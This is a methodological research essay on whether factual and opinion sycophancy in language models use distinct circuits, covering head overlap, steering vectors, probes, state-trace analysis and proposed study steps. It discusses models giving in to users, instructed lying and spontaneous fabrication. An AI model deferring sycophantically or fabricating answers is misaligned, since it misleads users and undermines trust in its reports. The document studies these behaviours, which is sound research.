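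In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same. When Pandey replaced factual judgment with another task that required the model to judge correctness, 13 heads still overlapped, but only 5 did when the replacement task lacked that requirement. So the overlap is greater than the ordinary reuse of heads across unrelated tasks. Genadi and colleagues found a lower overlap of 32% between sycophancy and truthfulness, possibly because they chose heads differently.

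Pandey also tested agreement with opinions on questions that have no correct answer. The top heads again overlapped, but the direction they wrote was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual correctness, with a cosine between −0.14 and 0.14. Baez and colleagues' cosine of −0.11 between the factual and opinion vectors in Llama is therefore compatible with both subtypes using the same heads. The same attention head can write both directions because its output is a vector, which can point in different directions for different inputs.

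The evidence for opinions is weaker than it looks. Pandey reports that the number of heads on all three lists was 51 to 1,755 times the number expected by chance. In a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, with 208 heads and lists of 15, the number expected by chance is 0.08, so a ratio of 51 would mean four shared heads. In a model with 5,120 heads and lists of 72, a ratio of 1,755 would mean 25 shared heads. The opinion test also compared agreement with disagreement on contested claims, whereas in Baez and colleagues' conversations the model first takes a neutral position and then abandons it.

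Pandey tested individual connections between heads in sycophancy, factual judgment and instructed lying by copying activity from one input into the processing of another. The connections' effects were correlated across the three tasks at 0.97 or above in Gemma-2-2B and 0.99 in Microsoft's Phi-4.

Disabling the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, so the heads had been limiting it. But the model's accuracy at judging statements hardly changed (69% to 70%). In neuropsychology, this would be a single dissociation between two tasks, though these tasks supposedly share a circuit. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference and not knowledge. Another possibility is that other components can take over when the model judges statements. In either case, the overlap shows that the same heads respond strongly in both tasks, but not that both tasks need them. Qwen3-8B's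 accuracy on the statements was 50% before and after. If half the statements were true, that is chance level, so it could hardly have fallen.

### Why one mechanism can yield two circuits

A circuit search can return different circuits for the same behavior because several sets of components may explain it equally well. Suppose 20 heads each contribute 5% of a model's tendency to give in, and a circuit has to preserve 85% of that tendency. Any 17 of the heads meet that threshold, so there are 1,140 equally good circuits. Searches on factual and opinion conversations might return different sets because of small random differences in the data. Their overlap could be as low as 0.70 (14 shared heads out of 20), even though all 20 heads contribute equally in both kinds of conversation. If the heads duplicate one another and any one is enough, the two searches could return circuits with no heads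 in common.

Running the search twice on separate samples of the same subtype would show how much of the difference is due to chance. It would not reveal duplicates that the search method consistently misses.

The choice of corrupted input can also create a difference between the circuits found. These searches detect only components whose activity differs between the two inputs in a pair. For example, a factual pair might differ in whether the user's claim is true, while an opinion pair differs in whether the user objects. Heads that respond to objections will then appear in the opinion circuit but not in the factual one, even if the model relies on them in both kinds of conversation.

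Ablation avoids some of these problems, but a model may compensate for the loss of a component, even without retraining, if other components carry the same information or become more active. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Pandey found that replacing the shared heads' activity with averages no longer had the expected effect. But copying the heads' normal activity into a corrupted run restored the original behavior, while copying the activity of random heads had almost no effect. The heads were therefore enough to produce the behavior but not essential to it. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, which is plausible. However, redundancy could explain any failed ablation, so the claim needs separate evidence, for example from finding the backup components and disabling them too.

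Jain and colleagues saw a similar pattern with directions. Adding a few directions to a neutral run of their Gemma model recovered 98% of the behavioral shift toward approval-seeking agreement, 86% of the shift toward warm agreement and 40% of the shift toward fearful agreement. But removing such directions from a run that was already sycophantic had little effect. It changed the model's predictions by at most about 6% as much as blanking out the whole layer did, after allowing for the effect of removing random directions.

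Compensation can also create a false dissociation. Suppose both subtypes of sycophancy normally depend on the same attention head, but the model has a backup for that head only in factual conversations. Disabling the head will then reduce opinion sycophancy and leave factual sycophancy unchanged, as in Chater's blackboard example.

### Detecting a state and controlling the response

Even for a single behavior, the direction that detects it may not be the one that controls it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about things that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 onward, a probe distinguished these questions from ones about real things with an AUC of 1.000. Yet about 70% of the time, the model made up an answer.

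The researchers compared two kinds of direction that detect invented things with one that makes the model refuse to answer. They built the refusal direction from the model's output weights by contrasting words that begin refusals, such as "cannot", with words that begin ordinary answers. One detection direction, also built from output weights, had a cosine of 0.12 with the refusal direction. The other, a difference in means, had a cosine of −0.06. Chance would give about ±0.02. Adding the difference in means to the model's activations made the model refuse less often, even though the same vector separated real from invented things perfectly.

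When Galeone and colleagues asked for data in JSON format, by contrast, the model always wrapped it in extra formatting marks, and a single direction could both detect the marks and remove them from every answer. All the answers were still correct, and none of 100 random directions had this effect. But a difference-in-means direction for the same behavior was almost perpendicular to this one, so a low cosine would have wrongly suggested that the behavior was hard to steer. Galeone and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity does not predict whether steering will work. A better sign was whether the controlling direction could also detect the behavior. The format direction detected the marks almost perfectly, whereas the refusal direction detected invented things with an AUC of only about 0.7.

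They also argue that detecting and refusing are separate computations, and call their evidence a double dissociation. Gemma detects invented things without refusing. A small Llama model refuses to answer questions about them, although its detection and refusal directions are also nearly perpendicular. This evidence is weak because each half comes from a different model. Llama also refuses selectively, so information about what is real must reach the components that produce its refusals. A single circuit that reads one direction and writes another would naturally have different directions for detection and control, so the angle between them doesn't show that they belong to separate circuits.

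To improve control, the researchers tilted the detection direction 15 degrees toward the refusal direction. Adding the tilted direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% on new questions about obviously invented things, and from 13% to 60% on questions about subtler inventions. It also caused the model to wrongly refuse one of 55 questions about real things. The tilt itself may not have helped, since in an earlier test with 20 invented things, the original direction produced refusals for 17 and the tilted one for 18.

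Training can also change a model's behavior substantially while barely changing how well probes transfer. Pandey trained two models to be less sycophantic, which reduced sycophancy by 93% in one and 46% in the other. Probes still transferred between sycophancy and factual judgment about as well as before, with AUC changing by no more than 0.05.

### The case for treating directions as mechanisms

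Researchers have good reason not to dismiss directions as mere measurements. Components pass information through the residual stream, so a direction that later components read is part of how the model works. Steering is an intervention, so if subtracting a vector reliably changes one behavior and not another, the model must process the two differently at some point. In the invented example, this test distinguishes the one-neuron design from the two-neuron design, which no probe can do.

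Attention heads are not necessarily a better unit of analysis than directions. If the same heads write one signal about facts and a perpendicular one about opinions, and later components respond differently to each, a list of heads would miss the difference between the two signals. Whether this counts as one mechanism or two depends on whether "mechanism" refers to the parts or to the signals they carry.

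Selective steering is also often all that a practitioner needs, so Vennemeyer and colleagues' results are valuable whichever components are involved. But steering tests need a comparison with random vectors. Luikham steered against fabrication in conversations where the model had fabricated without being told to. Vectors from instructed deception made 97% of the replies honest, vectors from spontaneous deception made 86% honest, and random vectors of the same size made 35% honest. The deception vectors clearly had a specific effect, but a study without this control would have overstated it.

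Selective steering still does not prove that the subtypes use separate circuits. As in Chater's allergy example, they may differ in only one small step, such as an early detector for each kind of pressure, and share every later component. Disabling those shared components would then reduce both subtypes.

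## What pattern of results would rule out a single shared process?

Researchers can rule out a single shared process only with results that no single quantity could produce, however strongly each intervention affects it and however sensitive each behavior is to it. The best candidate is a reversed association, in which two behaviors change in the same direction in one comparison and in opposite directions in another. Even then, the conclusion depends on an assumption about how the behaviors respond, and the result doesn't show how many systems or circuits produce them.

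### Strength times susceptibility

The simplest single-process model has one hidden quantity, such as a language model's readiness to give in. Steering vectors then differ only in how much they change that quantity (their strength), and behaviors differ only in how much their rates change in response (their susceptibility). A vector's effect on a behavior is the vector's strength times the behavior's susceptibility.

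Suppose the factual and opinion vectors have strengths s₁ and s₂, and factual and opinion sycophancy have susceptibilities r₁ and r₂. The two in-domain effects are then s₁r₁ and s₂r₂, and the two transfer effects are s₁r₂ and s₂r₁. The product of each pair is s₁s₂r₁r₂, so the ratio of the two products should be 1, even if one vector is weak or one behavior is hard to change.

The results Baez and colleagues published are enough to calculate the products below, though they did not run this test or report the products themselves. Each effect is the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest sycophancy rates across the steering coefficients.

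| Model | Vector | Effect on factual sycophancy | Effect on opinion sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Factual | 68 | 82 |
| Gemma | Opinion | 64 | 80 |
| Llama | Factual | 22 | 19 |
| Llama | Opinion | 11 | 59 |

In Gemma, the in-domain product is 68 × 80 = 5,440 and the transfer product is 64 × 82 = 5,248. The ratio is 1.04, so a single process fits almost perfectly. In Llama, the products are 22 × 59 = 1,298 and 11 × 19 = 209, a ratio of 6.2. Given the other three effects in Llama, the single-process model predicts that the opinion vector should change opinion sycophancy by 9.5 points, but the measured change is 59.

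The factual vector has twice the opinion vector's effect on factual sycophancy but only a third of its effect on opinion sycophancy. Neither vector is stronger on both, so unequal strength alone cannot explain the results.

### What could still explain Llama's results

Noise makes the ratio uncertain. If each run tested 100 conversations per subtype, a tenth of each dataset, and the five runs were independent, each effect would have a standard error of about 3 points. The true ratio would then probably lie between 3 and 13, still well above 1. The 11-point effect is the least reliable, because a straight line explained only 52% of the variation in the sycophancy rate, compared with at least 92% in every other condition. But chance tends to widen a range, so the true effect may be smaller than 11 points, which would make the true ratio larger.

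The choice of layer biases the ratio the other way. Baez and colleagues searched the middle third of each model's layers for the one where vectors had the greatest effect on their own subtype. This tends to favor layers whose in-domain effects are large by chance, which raises the ratio.

Dataset cues are a more serious possibility. If the factual vector partly encodes the wording of an apology, adding it could make Llama apologize for a factual error, which the judge model might label as sycophantic, but it would have less effect in a dispute about taste. More than one quantity would then affect the results, but the extra ones would concern wording, not separate ways of giving in. Baez and colleagues suggest that incidental features of the dataset may explain why steering factual sycophancy in Llama was weaker and less regular.

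The response may also be nonlinear. Imagine a single signal that affects both behaviors, but not evenly over its range:

| Part of the signal's range | Rise in factual sycophancy | Rise in opinion sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Lower half | 11 | 59 |
| Upper half | 22 | 19 |

One process would produce exactly the published effects if the opinion vector moved Llama through the lower half of the range and the factual vector moved it through the upper half. This is contrived but possible, because the researchers found their coefficients by trial and the two vectors may have covered different parts of the range. The four published ranges cannot rule this out, but the rates at each coefficient could.

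### Reversed association

Dunn and Kirsner proposed a test in 1988 that allows for nonlinear responses. It requires only that performance on each task always rises, or always falls, as the hidden quantity increases. The argument is short:

1. If performance on task 1 always rises with the hidden quantity, each score on task 1 corresponds to one value of that quantity.
2. That value also determines the score on task 2.
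3. The score on task 1 therefore determines the score on task 2. If both tasks rise with the quantity, plotting one against the other gives a single rising curve. If one rises and the other falls, it gives a single falling curve.

A reversed association breaks this rule because the two tasks' scores are positively related across some conditions and negatively related across others. *How to discover modules in mind and brain* (Henson, 2011) explains that this can appear with only three conditions. For example, both scores might rise from the first condition to the second, and then one might rise and the other fall from the second to the third.

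Opposite changes in two behaviors rule out a single shared process only if that process would move both in the same direction. A greater readiness to agree, for example, would make a model endorse more false claims and correct fewer of them, so opposite changes in those two rates are consistent with a single process. For two kinds of sycophancy, though, it is reasonable to expect that a shared readiness to give in would raise both. If that assumption holds, a single comparison in which one rises and the other falls would rule out the shared process.

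### The state-trace plot

A state-trace plot shows performance on one task against performance on the other, with one point for each condition. The invented numbers below illustrate what such a plot might look like for steering. Each cell gives the factual sycophancy rate, then the opinion sycophancy rate, in percent.

| Setting | One shared process | Two processes |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion vector subtracted | 20, 15 | 36, 10 |
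| Factual vector subtracted | 30, 25 | 20, 34 |
| Unsteered | 40, 40 | 40, 40 |
| Factual vector added | 50, 60 | 60, 46 |
| Opinion vector added | 55, 75 | 44, 70 |

If we plot factual sycophancy on the horizontal axis and opinion sycophancy on the vertical axis, a single process puts all five points on one rising curve. The opinion vector is stronger, so it moves the model further along this curve than the factual vector does.

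With two processes, the points form an X centered on the unsteered model, because the factual vector moves the model along a shallow line and the opinion vector moves it along a steep one. Adding the factual vector to the unsteered model raises both factual and opinion sycophancy. Replacing it with the opinion vector lowers factual sycophancy from 60% to 44% and raises opinion sycophancy from 46% to 70%, so no rising curve can pass through the points for both vectors.

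The plot also works for the earlier example, in which one signal usually falls just short of a threshold in factual conversations and just exceeds it in opinion ones. The points form a single curve that climbs steeply and then levels off, even though steering looks like a double dissociation.

Llama's results would probably not form a single curve. If each vector moved both rates equally far above and below their unsteered values, adding the factual vector would produce 5.5 points more factual sycophancy than adding the opinion vector but 20 points less opinion sycophancy, which would be a reversed association. The published ranges don't show whether the vectors moved the rates evenly.

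### How to build the plot with a steering coefficient

In psychology, a typical experiment tracks people's recognition of upright and inverted faces as they practice. Practice supplies the "trace", a series of points for each group of faces, and the groups are the "states". Researchers then ask whether the traces for familiar and unfamiliar ethnic groups lie on the same curve. In a steering experiment, the coefficient can take the place of practice, and the choice of vector can take the place of the group of faces:

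1. Choose a fixed set of new factual and opinion conversations in which the unsteered model gives in about half the time.
2. Add the factual vector at several positive and negative coefficients. At each one, measure both sycophancy rates, using the same layer and the same coefficient for both.
3. Do the same with the opinion vector.
4. Plot all the points with error bars in both directions, and test whether one rising curve can fit them.

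In the third invented comparison, factual sycophancy differs by 16 points between adding one vector and adding the other. With 100 conversations per setting, the standard error of that difference is about 7 points, so the result would be only moderately convincing. With 400 conversations per setting, the standard error is about 3.5 points.

The traces must also overlap in the range of rates they cover. If one vector produced only low rates and the other only high rates, a single curve could fit both, so the plot couldn't rule out a single shared process. Steering reduces this problem because both traces pass through the unsteered model, where the coefficient is zero.

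### When one quantity produces a reversed association

The argument's weak point is its assumption that performance on each task only rises or only falls as the hidden quantity increases. Ashby and Bamber (2022) give a counterexample in *State trace analysis*, drawn from research on how people sort objects into categories. In one task, only the first of two features matters, so performance improves as people give it more of their attention. In another, both features matter equally, so performance improves until the first feature gets half of the attention and then declines. Plotting performance on the two tasks against each other gives a curve that rises and then falls, so it contains a reversed association even though only the division of attention has changed.

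Steering could have the same problem. A large coefficient may make replies incoherent, so that as the coefficient increases, the rate of recognizable sycophancy rises at first and then falls. Researchers could check for this by plotting each rate against the coefficient, and could leave out the settings beyond the peak.

Steering in both directions also helps rule out a single shared process. Under Ashby and Bamber's conditions, changing one quantity can produce a curve that bends, but not one that crosses itself. Adding and subtracting two vectors produces a crossing if they move the model along different lines on both sides of its unsteered state. Only adding them would produce a V shape, which a single bent curve could explain.

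A reversed association also does not prove that the processes behind it can vary independently. *Beyond Existence* (Kadlec and van Rooij), published alongside *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (Dunn and Kirsner, 2003), gives a counterexample to Dunn and Kirsner's 1988 argument that it does. In the counterexample, a second process depends entirely on the first: p₂ = −p₁². Performance on one task is p₁ + p₂, which rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls. If performance on the other task rises steadily with p₁, the two tasks show a reversed association.

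Something similar could happen in a language model. A user's objection might make the model more inclined to concede, but a strong enough objection might also prompt it to check the facts. As objections got stronger, factual sycophancy would rise and then fall, while opinion sycophancy would keep rising. The two processes, conceding and checking, would both respond to the same signal.

### Counting quantities is not counting systems

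In *State-trace analysis*, Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014) applied the test to a neural network whose design they knew. The network, which had 20 hidden units, had to predict which of two stimuli would come next in a sequence. With each new stimulus, it also received a copy of the hidden units' previous activity. In some sequences, the third item of each group of three matched the first, and in others it differed. The researchers trained networks at learning rates of 0.15 and 0.4 and plotted progress on one kind of sequence against progress on the other.

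They expected one curve, because the learning rate changes only how fast the network learns. Instead, each learning rate produced its own curve, and the faster rate favored sequences in which the items matched. When they repeated the experiment with a simpler network that had one layer of adjustable connections and no memory of its earlier activity, all the points fell on one curve.

Yeates and colleagues concluded that the test can detect several processes inside what most psychologists would call a single system. They also concluded that a single curve doesn't establish a single process. Two processes will produce one curve if the manipulation always changes them together. Gemma's ratio of 1.04 therefore shows that one quantity is enough to explain the effects of these two vectors, but it doesn't show that Gemma has only one mechanism for giving in.

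Ashby and Bamber argue that a state-trace plot shows only how many quantities varied. This fits the network experiment, in which two quantities varied, the amount of training and the learning rate. In Ashby and Bamber's example, an experimenter fires a cannon, varying the barrel's angle, the amount of gunpowder and the ball's weight, and records the ball's greatest height, time in the air and distance traveled. The results lie on a two-dimensional surface, because the powder and the ball's weight affect them only through the speed at which the ball leaves the barrel.

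The number of processes is still a matter of opinion. One person might say there is a single process, governed by Newton's laws. Another might name two, one that sets the ball's speed and one that sets its direction. A third might name horizontal and vertical motion instead. The plot fits all three descriptions.

Ashby and Bamber prove a more general result. They define a single system as one in which any change to a parameter affects both tasks or neither. For every single-system model, they can construct a model with several systems that produces the same plot, and they can also do the reverse. The only exception is a plot with a perfectly horizontal or vertical stretch, where performance changes on one task but not the other. In practice, a flat line is hard to distinguish from a very slight slope, and a flat stretch near 0% or 100% may just be a floor or ceiling effect.

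A single sycophancy circuit could easily use two quantities. Suppose a model gives in when the user's objection is stronger than the model's confidence in its own position. The factual vector might mainly lower that confidence, which could matter more in factual disputes, while the opinion vector might mainly amplify the objection. The lines on the plot would form an X, even though the same components would compare the objection with confidence in every conversation.

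Ashby's *Is state-trace analysis an appropriate tool* (2014) first objected to using the method to count cognitive systems, and the dispute has narrowed since. *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool* (Dunn, Kalish and Newell, 2014) replied that the method rests on weaker assumptions than reasoning from dissociations and clearly supersedes such reasoning. But Dunn and colleagues also accept that no statistical procedure can settle the number of cognitive systems, because nobody has suitably defined "system". A later reply, *State-trace analysis — Misrepresented and misunderstood* (2020), defends the method as one useful part of testing a theory, not as decisive by itself.

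A reversed association does not show where the difference arises. Henson describes two brain regions that perform the same operation but receive input from regions that perform different operations. Measurements from the first two regions can show a reversed association even though the difference arises earlier. Steering narrows the possibilities, because a vector added at layer 10 cannot affect the same token's processing in earlier layers. The difference between two vectors' immediate effects must therefore arise at layer 10 or later. But once the model has written a word under steering, that word passes through every layer as new input, so earlier layers can contribute to the rest of the reply.

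### Separate modifiability

Saul Sternberg, a psychologist known for using reaction times to divide mental processes into stages, proposed a stricter criterion. Under his definition in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* (Sternberg, 2001), two parts of a process are modules if it is possible to change each without changing the other. The evidence consists of four findings. Applied to the two steering vectors, they would be:

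- The factual vector changes factual sycophancy.
- The factual vector does not change opinion sycophancy.
- The opinion vector changes opinion sycophancy.
- The opinion vector does not change factual sycophancy.

With only the first two findings, the measure of opinion sycophancy might be insensitive. The third finding shows that this measure can change. The fourth shows that factual sycophancy can stay the same while opinion sycophancy changes, but it is convincing only because the third shows that the opinion vector has an effect.

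Two of these findings are claims of no change, and Sternberg warns against accepting such claims just because a test found no significant difference. He suggests the kind of test used to compare a generic drug with the original, in which the researcher sets the largest change that would count as negligible and then has to show that the true change is smaller. With a limit of 5 percentage points and rates near 50%, this would take about 540 conversations with steering and another 540 without it, even if the observed difference were zero.

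Llama fails Sternberg's test with these two vectors because each also changed the other subtype, by 19 and 11 points. A different intervention might pass. If the effects in the table all have the same sign and simply add up, adding a full dose of the opinion vector and subtracting half a dose of the factual vector would cancel the 11-point effect on factual sycophancy. It would still change opinion sycophancy by 59 − 9.5 = 49.5 points. The same approach in Gemma would change opinion sycophancy by only about 3 points.

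If the vectors' effects add up, any ratio other than 1 means that some combination of the vectors can change one behavior alone, although the change would be very small if the ratio is near 1. Baez and colleagues varied the coefficients of both vectors together in Llama, so their data might already show whether this prediction holds. If it did, Llama would meet the criterion for separate control, but the two subtypes could still share most of their components.

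Sternberg's method divides the process behind one task into parts, and he distinguishes this from comparing different tasks. He would therefore not treat the two sycophancy rates as measures of two modules. Each subtype of sycophancy probably involves several steps, such as registering an objection and deciding whether to concede, and its rate reflects all of them.

Signal-detection theory, one of his examples, offers measures that come closer to individual steps. A language model's rates of agreement with true and false claims could be used to calculate how well it distinguishes the two and how inclined it is to agree. Suppose a model agrees with 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, and steering raises these rates to 98% and 58%. Under the theory's standard assumptions, the model has mainly become more inclined to agree, and it distinguishes true from false claims about as well as before.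 The raw rates alone would make the steering vector seem to act mainly on sycophantic agreement, because agreement rose by 28 points for false claims and 8 points for true ones.

Sternberg also requires that a manipulation change how a step operates without adding, removing or replacing steps. Steering may not meet this condition, so varying the conversation is safer. A researcher could vary how forcefully the user objects and, separately, choose facts that the model recalls more or less reliably, then test whether each change affects only one of the proposed steps.

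## What should a study show before it claims distinct circuits?

Before claiming that factual and opinion sycophancy have distinct circuits, researchers should show that disabling one set of components reduces only factual sycophancy and disabling another reduces only opinion sycophancy. They should also show that their procedure rarely gives this result when there is just one circuit. None of the six studies of sycophancy and deception shows both. The seven steps below describe a study that would do so, using Llama as the example.

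A 2009 experiment shows why a study needs to test its procedure. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that methods for explaining AI models also give plausible results on networks with random weights. It recommends running each analysis on a system that lacks the claimed mechanism. A study that claims distinct circuits would therefore run the same comparison on cases where the researcher knows there is only one circuit.

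### Step 1: Write down both predictions

Before fitting any probes, the researcher writes down what shared and separate components each predict, with numbers. For Llama, the predictions might be:

| Measurement | Shared components | Separate components |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the heads behind factual sycophancy | Both rates fall | Factual rate falls by 15 points or more, opinion rate changes by less than 5 |
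| Disable the heads behind opinion sycophancy | Both rates fall | Opinion rate falls by 15 points or more, factual rate changes by less than 5 |
| Run only the factual circuit on opinion conversations | Llama still gives in | Llama rarely gives in |
| Transfer a probe between subtypes | Good or poor | Good or poor |

In the last row, neither hypothesis predicts how well probes will transfer, because the same heads can write two different directions and separate components can write the same one. A researcher who had filled in this row in advance could not later present poor transfer as evidence of distinct circuits.

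*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that setting numerical thresholds before the analysis prevents researchers from quietly replacing a failed claim with a weaker one. Without a threshold, they could call a result with a 12-point side effect "largely selective".

### Step 2: Make the subtypes comparable

Matching the subtypes on in-domain AUC and number of examples rules out unequal difficulty as an explanation for poor or one-way transfer. Llama's subtypes already match on both. Wording is still a possible explanation, since a text-only classifier scored 0.88 and 0.84.

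One remedy is to drop the replies that the text classifier labels correctly with the most confidence, until its AUC falls to about 0.6. This uses up data quickly, and Baez and colleagues started with only 900 sycophantic factual replies from Llama.

Another option is to read the activation at the end of the user's objection, before Llama has written anything, so the probe can't rely on the wording of the reply. It can't rely on the wording of the objection either, because the objections in both subtypes come from the same ten phrases. But the model may not have settled on a response by then. Luikham found almost no signal of spontaneous deception at that point.

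A study should test the text-only baseline, as well as the probe, on new material. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compared a probe for a model's preferences with a classifier that used text embeddings, numerical summaries of a text's meaning. The researchers trained both on 13 topics and tested them on a fourteenth. The probe did better, and its lead was larger on unseen topics than on familiar ones, which suggests it detected more than the content of the text.

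*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests clearly beat a text-only baseline on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set of prompts, they lost much of this advantage and flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

A copy of the model with random weights provides another baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an older language model. The probes beat guessing at every layer, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on 100 randomized copies. Beating an AUC of 0.5 is therefore not enough. Probes trained on a randomized Llama would show how well a probe can do with the words alone, after an untrained network has processed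 them.

### Step 3: Split one subtype in half

Probes usually lose some accuracy even when the subtype stays the same. To measure this loss, a researcher can split the factual conversations in half by topic, then train a probe on one half (say, geography and science) and test it on the other (religion and history). Llama's AUC losses of 0.30 and 0.22 between subtypes would be unremarkable if this probe lost 0.25, but notable if it lost only 0.03.

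Other research suggests that the loss within a subtype can be substantial. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found that probes for grammatical sentences generalized across grammatical phenomena. But their accuracy was on average 14.0% higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena when they read the critical part of the sentence, and 6.6% higher when they read the end.

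Splitting by wording while keeping the facts the same isolates the effect of style on a probe's performance. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) expresses the same medical facts in four styles and subtracts a probe's AUC on each style from its AUC on textbook prose.

The loss can also depend on the layer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) trained probes on four wordings of a task and tested them on a fifth. At layers 24 and 32 the AUC never fell below 0.974, but probes in shallower layers seemed to rely on cues in the wording. To test this further, the paper specified in advance an experiment that trained probes on each wording alone and tested them on each of the others, for all 20 ordered pairs. A study of sycophancy should measure the loss within a subtype and the loss between subtypes at the same layer.

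The comparison is fair only if both probes have the same amount of training data. Half of the factual dataset has 250 examples per class, so the probes that compare subtypes should also use 250. The halves should also differ about as much as the subtypes do. Baez and colleagues could separate factual from opinion conversations almost perfectly, so a probe should be able to separate the halves almost perfectly too. But a split that is too drastic may create new subtypes. A model might well treat a dispute about a medication dose differently from one about the Nile, and the control would then hide a real difference.

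A single split could be unusual, so the researcher should try at least 20. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the standard formula for comparing a result with B control results:

p = (1 + number of control results at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1)

If the loss between subtypes is larger than the loss in all 20 splits, p is 1/21, or 0.048. This p-value is only a guide, because the splits reuse the same conversations.

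The same control works for the angle between steering vectors. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that for most datasets, a vector built from 150 examples had a cosine above 0.95 with one built from 500. The 150 examples were among the 500, which inflates the agreement. If that cosine was exactly 0.95, two vectors built from separate sets of 150 would have a cosine of about 0.86. With separate sets of 450, the number Baez and colleagues used per class, the cosine would be about 0.95. Sampling error this small could not explain Llama's cosine of −0.11 between subtypes, though a difference in topic or wording still might.

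### Step 4: Test every intervention on every behavior

The steering experiment should report each vector's effect on both kinds of sycophancy, agreement with true claims, factual accuracy and the share of unusable replies. The last three measures would show whether a vector reduces sycophancy only by making the model contrary or confused. The experiment should also report results at several strengths in both directions, so that the researcher can't pick only the strength at which the vector looks most selective. These results also provide the points for a state-trace plot.

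Control vectors show how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all. Luikham used six random directions, which by the formula above cannot give a p-value below 1/7, or about 0.14. With 20, the p-value could be as low as 1/21, or about 0.048.

Random directions are also a weak control, because most point where a model's activations hardly vary. A stronger control is a difference in means computed after shuffling the labels "sycophantic" and "not sycophantic", then rescaled to the length of the real vector. This vector comes from the same activations and tends to lie along the directions in which they vary most.

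Confidence intervals matter because steering studies often have few usable examples. Luikham's vector from instructed deception made 96.6% of fabricated replies honest, and the vector from spontaneous deception made 86.2% honest. These percentages fit 28 and 25 replies out of 29. If those were the counts, the 95% intervals run from 83% to 99% and from 69% to 95%. Both vectors clearly beat the random average of 35%, but the data don't establish that one works better than the other.

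### Step 5: Disable and patch the components

To test the claim of distinct circuits directly, a researcher has to search for the circuit behind each subtype and then test both circuits on both subtypes.

The two searches must use the same contrast, or they may find different components for that reason alone. For example, the researcher could pair every conversation with a copy in which the user accepts the assistant's first reply instead of objecting. Both searches would then look for components that respond to an objection. The searches also need the same continuous measure of giving in, such as how much more probable "You're right" is than "I understand you disagree" as the start of the model's reply. The final tests should still use complete replies, because a model can open politely and then hold its position.

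Suppose Llama gives in half the time, and the researcher disables four sets of attention heads in turn. The invented results below show a pattern that could easily mislead:

| Heads disabled | Factual sycophancy | Opinion sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Heads found only in the factual circuit | 24% | 48% |
| Heads found only in the opinion circuit | 51% | 22% |
| Heads found in both circuits | 15% | 12% |
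| Random heads from the same layers | 49% | 50% |

The second and third rows form a double dissociation. But the heads that both circuits contain have the largest effect, so the subtypes share most of their mechanism and each has a few heads of its own. A study that reported only the double dissociation would greatly overstate how separate the circuits are.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, ran half of such a test on small models trained to predict steps in logical proofs. Some tasks needed one rule and others combined several. When they disabled the components found only in the circuits for combined tasks, accuracy on those tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the matching single-rule tasks stayed at 99.5% or higher. This is a single dissociation, so the result could simply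 mean that combined tasks are easier to disrupt. The components' selectivity, relative to matched sets of other components, also varied by task.

Patching complements the test of disabling a circuit. The researcher copies the activity of the factual circuit's heads from a run with an objection into a run without one, and checks whether Llama gives in. Doing this for both circuits in both subtypes shows whether either circuit is enough to produce the other behavior. Patching can also reveal a circuit's role when disabling it has no effect because other components have compensated.

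Each circuit should also pass tests on its own subtype before anyone compares it with another. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict ones:

- The circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random example.
- Once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's performance should bear no relation to the full model's.
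- The circuit should have no connections that it could lose without a noticeable effect.

Two circuits that programmers had built into models by hand passed all three tests. Of four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models, one passed two tests, one passed one, and two failed all three. Shi and colleagues found that the discovered circuits were still far better than random ones, so failing these tests doesn't make a circuit worthless. But if the boundaries of single circuits are this uncertain, a small overlap between two of them is weak evidence that they are distinct.

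Overlap scores can also depend on details that papers rarely mention. Sheng and Fu found an overlap of 0.67 between the top ten attention heads in two versions of a model, one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero. But many heads had tied scores, and the software always broke ties in the same order. When they broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03. They recommend reporting the rule for breaking ties along with the search method, the cutoff, the type of component and a random baseline. The type of component can affect the result. Hanna and colleagues found a clearer division between formal and functional language tasks in circuits built from whole components or single neurons than in circuits built from connections.

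### Step 6: Repeat with new samples, wordings and models

Circuit searches are statistical estimates, but *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) notes that researchers seldom report how uncertain or stable their circuits are. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) measured stability by drawing four samples of 1,000 examples from a pool of about 10,000, running the search on each, and comparing all six pairs of circuits. Its improved search method was at least as stable as the standard one.

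Better methods can largely solve this part of the problem, at least in some networks. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a search run 40 times with different random seeds on 100 image classes. Even for the ten least stable classes, the circuits from any two runs overlapped by more than 0.95.

Rewording is a more serious threat to claims of distinct circuits. Wu and colleagues searched for the circuit behind subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, using sentences built from several templates, which fell into two groups. Circuits found with templates from the same group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups had almost nothing in common, although the task was the same.

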